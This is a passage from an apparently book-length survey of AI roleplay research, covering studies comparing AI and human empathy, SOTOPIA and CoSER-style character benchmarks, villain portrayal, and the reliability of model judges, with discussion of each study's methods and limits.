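Goal scores measure some skills that roleplay needs, since persuasion, tact and secrecy affect whether a character gets what they want. A villain who gives in at the first objection is dull to play against, and a spy who announces her mission spoils the plot. A private goal gives the other player something to discover. GPT-4's quick compromises hurt its scores and would also have been a weakness in a game.

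But the player and the character can want different things. If Mina's character, Tace, had a SOTOPIA card, her private goal would probably be to hide her part in what happened to Brannoch's brother. Mina had Tace confess about the lantern because it made a better scene. A rater following the instructions might give Tace 0 for her goal, 9 for believability, 1 for knowledge, −9 for the secret, −3 for the relationship and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.3, well below Giselle's 2.6 for getting a discount on a phone.

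Other scoring schemes don't solve this. *SocialEval*, for instance, scores the outcome separately from the interpersonal skill a character shows while pursuing it, so a character who loses tactfully would get some credit. But neither score captures that Mina lost on purpose so that Owen could throw a lantern into a river.

In a test closer to roleplay, researchers would keep the private goals, tell both players they may abandon them whenever that makes a better story, and ask each player afterwards whether they would like to play with the other again.

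## Empathy in written conversation, compared with people

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy means sharing some of that feeling. Empathic concern, or compassion, means caring about the person's trouble and wanting to help. A person can have one without another. A con artist may understand a lonely widow very well without caring about her, and a father can want to console a toddler over a broken biscuit without feeling upset himself.

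The experiments measure perceived empathy, not empathy in the writer of a reply. Researchers show people the reply and ask how far they agree with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for", which Wenger and colleagues used. A headline claim that AI is more empathic than people therefore means that readers rated its text higher.

### A chatbot against crisis-line volunteers

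Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 people in total. In the first three, participants read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4 (January 2024 version). They rated each reply on a five-point scale for how well it reflected the writer's emotions, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. In the first experiment, the human replies came from five people a panel had picked as the most compassionate of ten online recruits. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50.

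The researchers report an effect size of d = 0.73. Since every participant rated both sides, d is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 77% of participants gave GPT-4 the higher average rating.

The third experiment used replies by five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. When replies were unlabelled, GPT-4 scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers, and participants picked its reply as the better one 74% of the time. When another group saw which reply came from AI, the lead shrank to 0.38 points and participants picked GPT-4's reply 62% of the time. In the fourth experiment, which labelled every reply, GPT-4 had its smallest lead for understanding (3.23 to 2.99) and its largest for caring (3.24 to 2.69). Critics are surest that machines lack caring, but participants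 rated it only by whether the text expressed concern and offered support.

The volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where they can ask a question, wait and hear a voice change. In this study, each of them wrote one reply to a stranger's paragraph. The online recruits did as well as the volunteers, so crisis training seems to make little difference to a single written reply. But only five volunteers took part, and having hundreds of raters doesn't make that sample larger.

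Doctors do even worse against models. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, covers eight studies of empathy, and in nearly all of them model replies scored at least as high as doctors' replies. In one from 2023, clinicians rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were answering questions on a public forum, and their replies were much shorter. The comparison fairly reflects how busy doctors write online, but it is a poor test of how much empathy a person can express.

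A model also has an advantage that has little to do with feeling. It has learned from an enormous number of consoling messages, so its reply resembles a consensus about what to say, while each human reply is one person's single attempt.

### The same words under another name

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants rated replies to their own problems. They described a complicated situation they were dealing with and later came back to read a reply written by either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Separately, the researchers varied whether they told participants that the reply came from a human or an AI. Some participants therefore read an AI's reply labeled as human, and others read a human's reply labeled as AI, which let the researchers separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label.

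AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, partly because they kept to emotional support, while human writers often moved on to practical suggestions. But labeling a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard, whether a person or an AI had written it. The two effects were about equally strong, so correctly labeled human and AI replies made people feel about equally heard.

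Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, tested how people's ratings of a reply depend on who they think wrote it. Across nine experiments with 6,282 people, an AI wrote every reply, and only the stated author changed. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back, and then rated the reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic, with d = 0.34. Here d is the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the ordinary spread of ratings. A random reader from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. The figure can't be compared directly with Ovsyannikova's 0.73 because different people saw each label in this experiment.

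Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this experiment for a class project, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4 and 272 participants after exclusions. The label effect was somewhat larger, at 0.47, so a newer model did not remove it. The label had little effect on how well readers thought the writer understood them, but more on whether they thought the writer shared their feelings or cared. Rubin and colleagues likewise traced most of the effect to replies that stressed sharing and caring. Readers seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but they doubt that it shares their feelings or cares.

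Replies can also get lower ratings when readers believe a human wrote them with AI help. Rubin's participants gave lower ratings to replies labeled as human when they suspected, without any prompting, that the writer had used AI. Zhao found no clear sign of this in her smaller sample. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants rated identical advice as less empathic when it was attributed to a human and an AI together than when it was attributed to a human alone, and no more empathic than when it was attributed only to an AI. Players may likewise find a game master less empathic if they know the lines are picked from a model's suggestions, as in the *Adventure AI* podcast.

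*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong et al., 2026) reviews this work and describes "two dueling effects": readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but rate any text lower when they think an AI wrote it. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the human replies are. GPT-4 was still rated above Toronto's volunteers when its replies were labelled as AI, but in the study by Yin and colleagues, the label cancelled the AI's lead over people.

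People also differ a lot in how they react to a partner they know is a machine. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026) studied a chatbot that helps people reinterpret stressful events. One user complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another could tell it was a bot but still felt it was trying to be understanding. An average label effect of a third of a standard deviation could reflect strong reactions in some people and almost none in many others.

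### What people give up for a human reply

In each round of the choice experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from a deck marked "human" or "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, participants instead described six of their own experiences and chose a source for each. About eight hours later, the researchers began sending them replies that a person or GPT-4o had written for them.

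| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in perceived empathy (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online workers | Undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected online writers and crisis volunteers | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online workers | Online workers, each writing to one participant | 58% | 0.26 |

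The preference for humans was consistent but modest. In the first study, participants chose the human in between 11 and 12 of 20 rounds on average, and a quarter of them chose the AI more often than not. The AI's lead varied much more, and it nearly vanished in the third study, which reused replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, including those by crisis volunteers. The AI had no reliable advantage over good human replies in authenticity or in how connected people felt to the writer.

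People rated only the replies they had chosen. They may have picked the AI for problems where they expected it to do well, so its higher rating could partly reflect that choice. Choice seems to matter, since in the live conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, only people who had chosen the AI rated it above a human. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, and their AI still wrote the better ones.

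Wenger's participants who chose a human gave up a reply they would probably have rated higher, but they didn't have to pay or wait. Some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available at once, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. So people want something from a human reply that ratings of the text don't measure.

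### Getting close to an invented student

A single reply is very different from a scene, in which partners trade turns and gradually reveal themselves. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to roleplay. In it, 492 students did a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions.

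The researchers asked Google's Bard, running on PaLM 2, to invent six typical 25-year-old students and answer all the questions as those students. Twenty real students had answered the same questions in a laboratory, believing that a partner in the room would read their answers, and the researchers used six of these sets of answers. Each participant met either an invented student or a real one, and the label could be true or false.

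On light topics, participants felt no closer to the real students than to the invented ones. On personal topics, participants who thought they were talking to a human felt closer to the invented students. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to the real students. The invented students disclosed more about themselves, their feelings and their relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. A real student who writes about a painful memory reveals something private to a stranger in the same room, whereas an invented student has no privacy to lose. When their partner was labeled as AI, participants felt less close and wrote shorter answers, but they still felt closer to their partner at the end than at the start.

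The researchers collected all the partners' answers in advance and made sure that none referred to anything the participant had said. People still felt closer to these partners, which shows how much closeness self-disclosure can create by itself, but the experiment didn't test whether a model listens well. It tested something more like Owen's first speech about his brother's boat, before Ruth has answered it. The model used, PaLM 2, is also old. A current model in a live exchange could adapt its answers to the partner, which would probably help it, although it could also lose track of its invented past.

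### Does the comforter have to feel anything?

Some psychologists and philosophers think these results leave out an essential part of empathy. Anat Perry, who led the work with Rubin, has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. On this view, a person's attention is meaningful because it is limited. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning shows that you matter to her, because she could have gone to bed, whereas a chatbot would have stayed for anyone. Similarly, a card from a colleague means something different once you learn that her secretary sent it on her behalf, even if the words are the same. This explains why people rate a reply they had liked lower once they learn that a machine wrote it, and why they would wait a week for a human one.

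Other researchers care most about how the reply affects the person who receives it. Michael Inzlicht's *In praise of empathic AI* introduces a paper on where empathic AI would help and where it would harm. Inzlicht also worked on the Ovsyannikova and Wenger studies. Human empathy is limited because people avoid it when it is tiring, favor those who resemble them, and are sometimes asleep when others need it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong says of AI that "it's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient". If someone with nobody to call at two in the morning feels understood, and knows that a program wrote the reply, it is hard to say how the program's lack of feeling has harmed them.

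Wenger and colleagues tested part of the first argument, the claim that people value effort. Participants felt more heard when they thought the writer had tried hard, and the link was mostly stronger for human writers. But they thought the AI had tried harder. They may have been answering as though the AI were a person, or judging effort by length and polish. Either way, a paragraph of AI text can give the impression of effort that is supposed to set human empathy apart. This helps the critics as much as their opponents, because people who see effort in text that took none are mistaken, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with that if only the recipient's experience counts.

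*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* replies to Perry differently, arguing that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not her child believes it is genuine, so the value of empathy can't depend wholly on the recipient's attitude to the giver. This is right, and it weakens any case against AI that relies only on the label effect, since attitudes to machines may change. But the example also supports Perry, because the parent really does care, whatever the child believes.

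The experiments are weaker evidence in this dispute than they appear, because in most of them the human replies weren't acts of empathy in Perry's sense either. Undergraduates wrote to fictional sufferers, and crisis volunteers responded to a set of ten paragraphs. They spent some time on their replies, but not for the sake of the person who read them. In the study by Yin and colleagues and the fourth study by Wenger and colleagues, people did write to a real person about that person's own life, but the writers were strangers. A fair test of the first view would use friends, and Wenger and colleagues ask how AI would compare with someone the recipient has a relationship with.

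### Comfort inside a story

The first view is weaker in a fictional scene. Suppose Brannoch throws the lantern into the river and sits down on the bank, and Ruth plays an old toll-keeper who sits beside him and says, "Your brother always paid for two. In case you were coming along behind." The toll-keeper is fictional and feels nothing, and Ruth doesn't grieve for the brother, whom Owen made up an hour ago. If comfort required somebody who shares the sufferer's grief, no human player could comfort Brannoch either. A model that wrote the line would be in the same position as Ruth, and the quality of the line is what matters.

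Now suppose Owen lost his brother last year and Ruth knows it. The toll-keeper still speaks the line, but it affects Owen himself. Ruth has to judge whether he wants the scene to go on, whether a joke would be a relief, and whether to stop the game and put the kettle on. If she gets it wrong, she could hurt a friend. Everything Perry says about attention applies again here, because Ruth is caring for Owen through Brannoch.

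A defender of the model could reply that Owen might find the scene easier with a machine. People often disclose more when they don't expect to be judged, and a fictional brother also lets him express grief without admitting it is his own. If he feels better by the end of the evening, the roleplay has helped him. But the model would have to detect that the grief was partly real, and it would have only his messages in the scene as evidence unless he had told it about his brother.

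Some habits that score well in the empathy experiments would also make the toll-keeper less convincing. In Ovsyannikova's fourth experiment, a reply scored higher for understanding if it paraphrased the person's experience and asked for more, and higher for validation if it agreed with the person's feelings. "It sounds as though you are carrying a great deal of grief" would score well on that questionnaire but would be out of character for a gruff old toll-keeper. GPT-4 had the same habit of restating its partner's words in the SOTOPIA games. The replies rated most comforting may therefore make a character less convincing, and a model that consoles well by default still has to learn to do it gruffly.

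Nobody seems to have run the label experiment inside a story. Researchers could give players the same in-character line, tell half of them that a human wrote it, and ask separately how well it comforted the character and how well it comforted the player. If Perry is right, the label should affect the player's comfort much more than the character's.

### After a month, and after a year

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence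 on the chatbot and problematic use.

Because the trial assigned participants at random, it gives evidence about the effects of voice and topic. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, though it tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used the voices seemed at first to be less lonely and dependent than people who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

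In the finding that got the most attention, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with others. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned how many hours people spent with it. Heavy use may have left less time for friends, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

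Gallup's 2026 survey is much larger but provides even less evidence about cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the rest. Because Gallup surveyed each person only once, the results can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, as the researchers acknowledge. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, but the results don't show whether AI was adding to their friendships or replacing some of them.

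Other answers suggest that AI companions are not a close substitute for friends. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries users tended to rate their AI companionship as middling. The share who called it high quality ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. Gallup's researchers warn against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things from a chatbot than from a friend.

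## Benchmarks for staying in character

A gruff toll-keeper who starts talking like a counsellor has slipped out of character. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well models avoid this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can run it on a new model. Most roleplay benchmarks measure character fidelity, or how closely a character's words and actions match the persona. Language models do nearly all of the scoring.

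### How CoSER stages a scene

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, built one of the most elaborate of these tests from 771 novels and other books on a "best books ever" list from the site Goodreads. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the conversations, describe each setting, profile each character and note what that character wanted at the time. The test draws on 29,798 conversations and 17,966 characters. The spoken lines come from the books, but Claude inferred some of the gestures and private thoughts.

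The test uses 200 conversations, all from the last tenth of a book. The model under test, called the actor model, performs each one as follows:

1. A second model picks who speaks next.
2. The actor model receives the setting, that character's profile and motivation, and the profiles of the others. It writes the character's next turn, which can combine a private thought, an action and speech.
3. The second model picks another character, and the actor model plays that one too, without seeing the first character's thoughts or motivation.
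4. Sometimes the turn goes to the "environment", such as a jeering crowd, which GPT-4o plays.
5. The scene stops when the second model ends it, or after 20 turns.

Wang and colleagues call this given-circumstance acting, after the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, who had actors perform under specified conditions. Without the private thoughts, GPT-4o's average score fell from 60.0 to 56.9 and Qwen-2-72B's from 57.1 to 52.0.

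In a CoSER scene, each character's thoughts and motives are hidden from the others, so the scene is more like a SOTOPIA game between two players than a script by one writer. But every partner is a copy of the model being tested, so a weak model gets weak partners and a strong one never faces a partner that plays differently. Two later papers use a separate model as the partner. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the model being tested plays only the protagonist, and Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, always plays everyone else. In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), GPT-4o plays the partner in 30-turn CoSER scenes.

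### From faults to a score

The judge, GPT-4o by default, reads the finished scene alongside the author's original. It goes through the scene four times, looking for a different kind of fault each time:

- Anthropomorphism: do the characters behave like people?
- Character fidelity: do they match their profiles?
- Storyline quality: does the scene flow naturally and make sense?
- Storyline consistency: do the characters react as they did in the book?

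Each fault gets a severity from 1 to 5, and the score for each of the four is

score = 100 − 5 × (sum of severities) + 1.5 × (number of turns)

The last term adjusts the score for length, since longer scenes contain more faults. Wang and colleagues chose 1.5 after finding that, in 1,200 scenes, each extra turn lowered the score by about 1.6 points.

In one scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both Elizabeth Bennet and her father. For character fidelity, the judge listed three faults: Elizabeth admits her feelings about Mr Darcy too openly (severity 4), Mr Bennet is too tender (3), and both lack their usual wit (3). The published score of 80 is consistent with a scene that ran the full 20 turns, which would start at 100, lose 50 points for these faults and gain 30 for its length. For storyline consistency, the judge found four faults with a total severity of 14, which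 gives a score of 60.

These criticisms are sensible. Claude's Elizabeth explains her emotions in full, much as GPT-4 revealed its target price in the phone haggle. But the fourth measure suits roleplay poorly because it counts any departure from the book as a fault. Ruth would be delighted if Owen, playing Mr Bennet, decided to make him finally tender with his daughter.

### Four simpler designs

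Most other benchmarks test less than a full scene. Suppose the character were Brannoch, the ferryman. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, would give the model his profile and some dialogue and score the next reply. CharacterBench (2025) works in a similar way but is much larger, with 22,859 samples and 3,956 characters according to *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). PersonaGym (2024) would ask Brannoch a question suited to a ferryman, such as what he does when a passenger can't pay. InCharacter (2024) would interview him with questions adapted from a psychological questionnaire, and a model would work out his personality from the answers. The researchers then compare this with the personality that fans have voted for on a website, so the test only works for characters who already have fan votes.

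| Benchmark | What the model does | What it needs for a high score | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | Plays every character in a scene | Few faults of four kinds | A general model, usually GPT-4o |
| CharacterEval | Writes one reply | High marks on 12 qualities, including empathy and knowledge | A model trained for this test |
| CharacterBench | Writes one reply | High marks for memory, knowledge, persona, emotion, morality and believability | A model trained for this test |
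| PersonaGym | Answers questions one at a time | High marks on five qualities, including manner of speech and avoiding toxic language | A general model |
| InCharacter | Answers a personality interview | The same personality that fans see in the character | A general model |

In an interview, a model can recite a persona that it then fails to act on. Interviews also assume that the character will cooperate, although refusing to answer a psychologist's questions may be in character. When Wang and colleagues tested models they had trained on dialogue from books with InCharacter, the models tended to give very short answers or decline to answer. The researchers had to add an instruction to be honest and detailed.

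### What the scores show

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. GPT-4o Mini averaged 57.9 on CoSER in 2025 with GPT-4o as judge, but 45.1 in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o Mini itself as judge. *ACTOR* (November 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna as judge and made no attempt to match the original scores.

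The table below shows some of Xu and colleagues' results. The second and third rows show the same small model before and after extra training in reasoning about its character.

| Actor model | Storyline consistency | Anthropomorphism | Character fidelity | Storyline quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
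| Qwen2.5 7B, extra training | 55.8 | 44.7 | 37.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.1 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 46.8 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 | 45.9 |

Storyline quality separates the strong models from the weak ones most clearly. GPT-5-Chat leads the untrained Qwen model by 13 points on storyline quality, 5 on character fidelity and 2 on anthropomorphism, but is slightly behind on consistency with the book. In the 2025 scores, character fidelity separated the models about as well as storyline quality did, with GPT-4o leading Qwen-2-7B by 17 points on each.

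The averages are harder to believe. The small Qwen model beats GPT-5-Chat after extra training that was meant to improve character fidelity but left that score almost unchanged. In a comparison run by Xu and colleagues, five PhD candidates preferred scenes from the trained small models to scenes from the untrained ones 70% of the time. They did not compare a trained model with GPT-5-Chat, so that result rests on GPT-4o Mini's judgement. GPT-5-Chat is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably score higher if GPT-4o Mini could recognise the difference.

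Simpler benchmarks show smaller differences between models. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five open models scored between 4.46 and 4.68 out of 5 on PersonaGym. The same five scored between 22 and 40 on CoSER. On InCharacter, GPT-4o matched the fans' ratings on 77% of individual personality traits and Llama 3.1 8B on 65%. The gap was wider for whole personalities, where GPT-4o was right for 33% of characters and Llama for 16%. CharacterBench shows most clearly where small models are weak. In Tang and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5 7B scored 4.9 out of 5 for keeping a character's morals stable but 2.4 for getting facts about the character right.

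None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether a character changes over hundreds of turns. They also have three problems that affect even short scenes.

### Characters the model already knows

A model asked to play Harry Potter was trained on the books and probably on thousands of pages of fan fiction. It may play him well from memory but play Brannoch, who exists only in Owen's notes, poorly. To test this, Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt. After the model replied, they put the name back so that the judge would treat replies to the named and anonymous prompts alike.

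On CharacterEval's measure of character consistency, which runs from 1 to 5, the changes were small. GPT-4o fell from 2.88 to 2.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.25 to 3.23, while Llama 3.1 405B barely changed (2.907 to 2.913). Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and most of it came from a lower score for whether the character behaved as it should (2.84 to 2.61). On a second benchmark, GPT-4o Mini compared the two versions of each reply and more often preferred the one by a model that knew the name.

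Peng and Chen conclude that earlier scores may have benefited from memory. That seems right, but their method could have missed much of the benefit, because they hid only the name of the character being played. Harry Potter's profile still listed Ron and Hermione as his friends, so a model could easily identify him without his name.

Jun and colleagues found that models played famous characters about as well as invented ones. They compared 109 characters from well-known films and series with 102 invented ones, giving each a profile of roughly 550 to 620 words in the same format. On PersonaGym, models scored at most 0.07 points out of 5 higher with the famous characters. On CoSER, all five models did slightly better with the invented characters, though the difference was significant for only one. Language models had written the invented characters, which may have made them easier for other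 language models to play.

Together the two studies suggest that memory matters mostly when the profile is thin. Peng and Chen also found some evidence for this. GPT-4o inferred a four-letter personality type from the anonymous profile, and adding that type to the prompt raised its consistency score from 2.80 to 2.98, about twice the drop from hiding the name. Adding the type had no effect on Llama. This is good news for a gaming group, since Owen can write a page about Brannoch but can't add him to the training data.

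### Villains and other selfish people

Immoral characters cause a larger and more consistent drop. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, picked 800 characters from CoSER's books, 200 at each of four moral levels. The top level has paragons such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*, followed by good people with flaws, then egoists, and finally villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. They scored each portrayal with a formula much like CoSER's:

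S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the total severity of the faults, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks.

In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a wary exchange of hints and smiles, and the judge found one fault in its portrayal of Maeve, with a severity of 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two characters shout insults, and its Maeve blurted out where a vital key was. The judge found two faults in that portrayal, with severities of 5 and 3. If Maeve spoke four times in each version, GLM-4.6 would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

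On average, the models scored 3.21 as paragons, 3.14 as flawed but good characters, 2.71 as egoists and 2.62 as villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best, at 2.96, although it ranked tenth on Arena, a public leaderboard for general chat. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second on Arena and scored 2.48 as a villain. Letting models reason before they wrote didn't help.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest, helpful and harmless. The scores suggest that training for helpfulness and honesty interferes more than training for harmlessness. Most of the drop in scores comes between flawed good people and egoists, and villains score only slightly lower than egoists. Among villains' traits, the judge deducted most for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Francis Begbie, the violent thug in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest villains to play. Models can apparently play open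 aggression well enough, but have trouble with characters who act friendly while pursuing only their own interests.

Jun and colleagues' 2026 work supports the link to training. Across 211 characters, all five models they tested scored lower on CoSER when playing immoral characters than moral ones, by 5.9 to 9.2 points. They also compared one model before and after its final stage of alignment training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of reply people prefer. Its character fidelity score stayed about the same for moral characters (15.9 before, 16.7 after) but fell by roughly half for immoral ones (13.4 before, 7.0 after).

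They then rewrote the profiles to reverse each character's morality. With Qwen3-235B, turning good characters bad lowered the score by 22 points, while turning bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. If only morality had changed, the two figures should have been about equal. Rewriting may also damage a profile, perhaps by making the character less coherent. If it does equal damage in both directions, morality accounts for about 13 of the 22 points and the rewriting for about 9.

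The scoring could also explain part of the gap. PersonaGym gives marks for avoiding toxic language, so a model may lose points for playing a villain faithfully. Model judges have also had safety training and may misjudge villains. But Jun and colleagues' human raters saw the same trend, so the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This weakness matters more at a game table than in most uses of a chatbot, because the game master plays nearly all the villains and players like rogues too. Mina's smuggler, Tace, would probably count as an egoist, at least until she confesses. The models in the 2025 study are all at least a year old, and newer ones may lie more convincingly in character, but the open models that Jun and colleagues tested in 2026 still had this weakness.

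### Whether model judges share human taste

Several papers from 2026 compare a model judge with human judges, with very different results. In *EvolvingWorld*, three annotators chose between pairs of stories that models had acted out. In *From Facts to Insights*, two annotators scored how characters answered 200 queries. In *LegalWorld*, law students rated simulated lawyers, judges and clients. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, where models play patients so that medical students can practise, six annotators rated 12 conversations.

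| Study | Human raters | How well the model judge agreed with them |
|---|---|---|
| *EvolvingWorld* | 3 annotators, majority vote | Same preference in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the quality they judged |
| *From Facts to Insights* | 2 annotators | Correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 |
| *LegalWorld* | Law students | Within one point for 93% of lawyers, 81% of judges and 57% of clients |
| *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset* | 6 annotators, 2 for each conversation | Correlations of 0.08 for naturalness, 0.46 for fluency and 0.76 for coherence |
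| *CoSER* (2025) | 3 annotators, 20 scenes each | Same preference in 65% to 78% of cases, depending on the judge |

Some of this variation comes from how hard the models were to tell apart. In *EvolvingWorld*, one pair compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-4o, a much older model, and almost any judge should see the difference. CoSER's annotators compared seven models, several of them close in quality. The 65% is also less impressive than it sounds, since random guessing would agree with people half the time.

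Human raters don't always agree with one another. The two annotators in *From Facts to Insights* had a correlation of 0.88, so the judge was nearly as good as a second person. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five people who knew roleplay well rated 450 lines, and their agreement was between 0.55 and 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree about which line sounds natural, a judge has no single human standard to match. The French annotators showed almost no agreement, and they rated only 12 conversations, so the French judge's 0.76 for coherence is probably partly luck.

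In *LegalWorld*, the judge may have been right where it disagreed with people. It flagged clients for talking like lawyers, which the law students didn't mind. Because the students work with legal language every day, they may not have noticed that an ordinary client wouldn't use it.

CoSER's rankings depend heavily on which model acts as judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of seven models. With DeepSeek-V3, Claude was about level with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. GPT-4o ranked itself first, but the human annotators ranked it third, well behind Claude. Wang and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores to writing like their own. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people most often, 78% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. BLEU, a decades-old formula that counts the short runs of words two texts share, agreed with people 75% of the time when used to compare each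 scene with the author's original.

I think such a crude formula succeeded more because of how the annotators judged the scenes than because it captures good acting. They could see the original conversation, so they probably rewarded scenes that resembled it.

Xu and colleagues noticed a more worrying problem while training models to score well with a judge. The scores kept rising, but the models still produced stock gestures and lines that would have suited almost any character. A judge that rewards such lines is a poor measure of how well a model stays in character, and averaging over thousands of scenes doesn't help, because the error is always in the same direction.

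### The author as the human baseline

Almost every score above compares one model with another. Nobody gave a person the same profile, motivation and setting and asked them to play the scene, so we don't know whether 46 on CoSER is what an amateur making little effort would score or better than most actors would. The work on villains also lacks a human comparison, and people may find deceitful characters harder to play than kind ones too.

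Wang and colleagues made one comparison with human work. For 100 scenes from their test, they had DeepSeek-R1 score both the human author's dialogue and GPT-4o's, without telling it what the original was. The human authors' dialogue scored 85.1 and GPT-4o's 76.2.

Jane Austen's Elizabeth Bennet can't really be out of character, because Austen decided what her character is. So most of the 15 points that the judge took off the original dialogue must be for faults that aren't there, or for things lost when Claude removed the surrounding narration. That makes 85 a rough ceiling for this judge, and GPT-4o scored 9 points below it. When the same judge could see the originals, it gave GPT-4o only 48, though possibly on different scenes. Much of the gap between GPT-4o and a perfect score on CoSER is therefore probably a penalty for differing from the original dialogue.

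But an author's dialogue is a poor substitute for a human player's. Jane Austen wrote both sides of the conversation, knew how the story would end and could revise a line as often as she liked. Someone who had to answer as Mr Bennet without knowing what Elizabeth would say next would do worse, and so might most professional actors. The comparison may therefore be too hard on the model. It could also be unfair because DeepSeek-R1 was almost certainly trained on *Pride and Prejudice* and may score famous lines highly for that reason.

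A proper baseline would not take much time. Two improvisers could each take one character's profile and motivation, without seeing the other's, and type up to 20 turns. At about fifteen minutes a scene, 100 scenes would take each of them 25 hours. The invented characters that Jun and colleagues made would suit this best, because neither the players nor the judge could already know them. Judging would probably take each rater no more than 25 hours, since CoSER's annotators needed about fifteen minutes to read and score seven versions of a single scene, though they found it hard work.

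## Losing character and plot over long sessions

CoSER's scenes stop after 20 turns, but the forum campaigns that Callison-Burch and colleagues collected averaged 910. At about 70 words a turn, an average campaign is as long as a short novel. A model that plays Elizabeth Bennet well for 20 turns may be out of character by turn 300, or forget that Mr Darcy has already proposed.

### Why length is hard for a model

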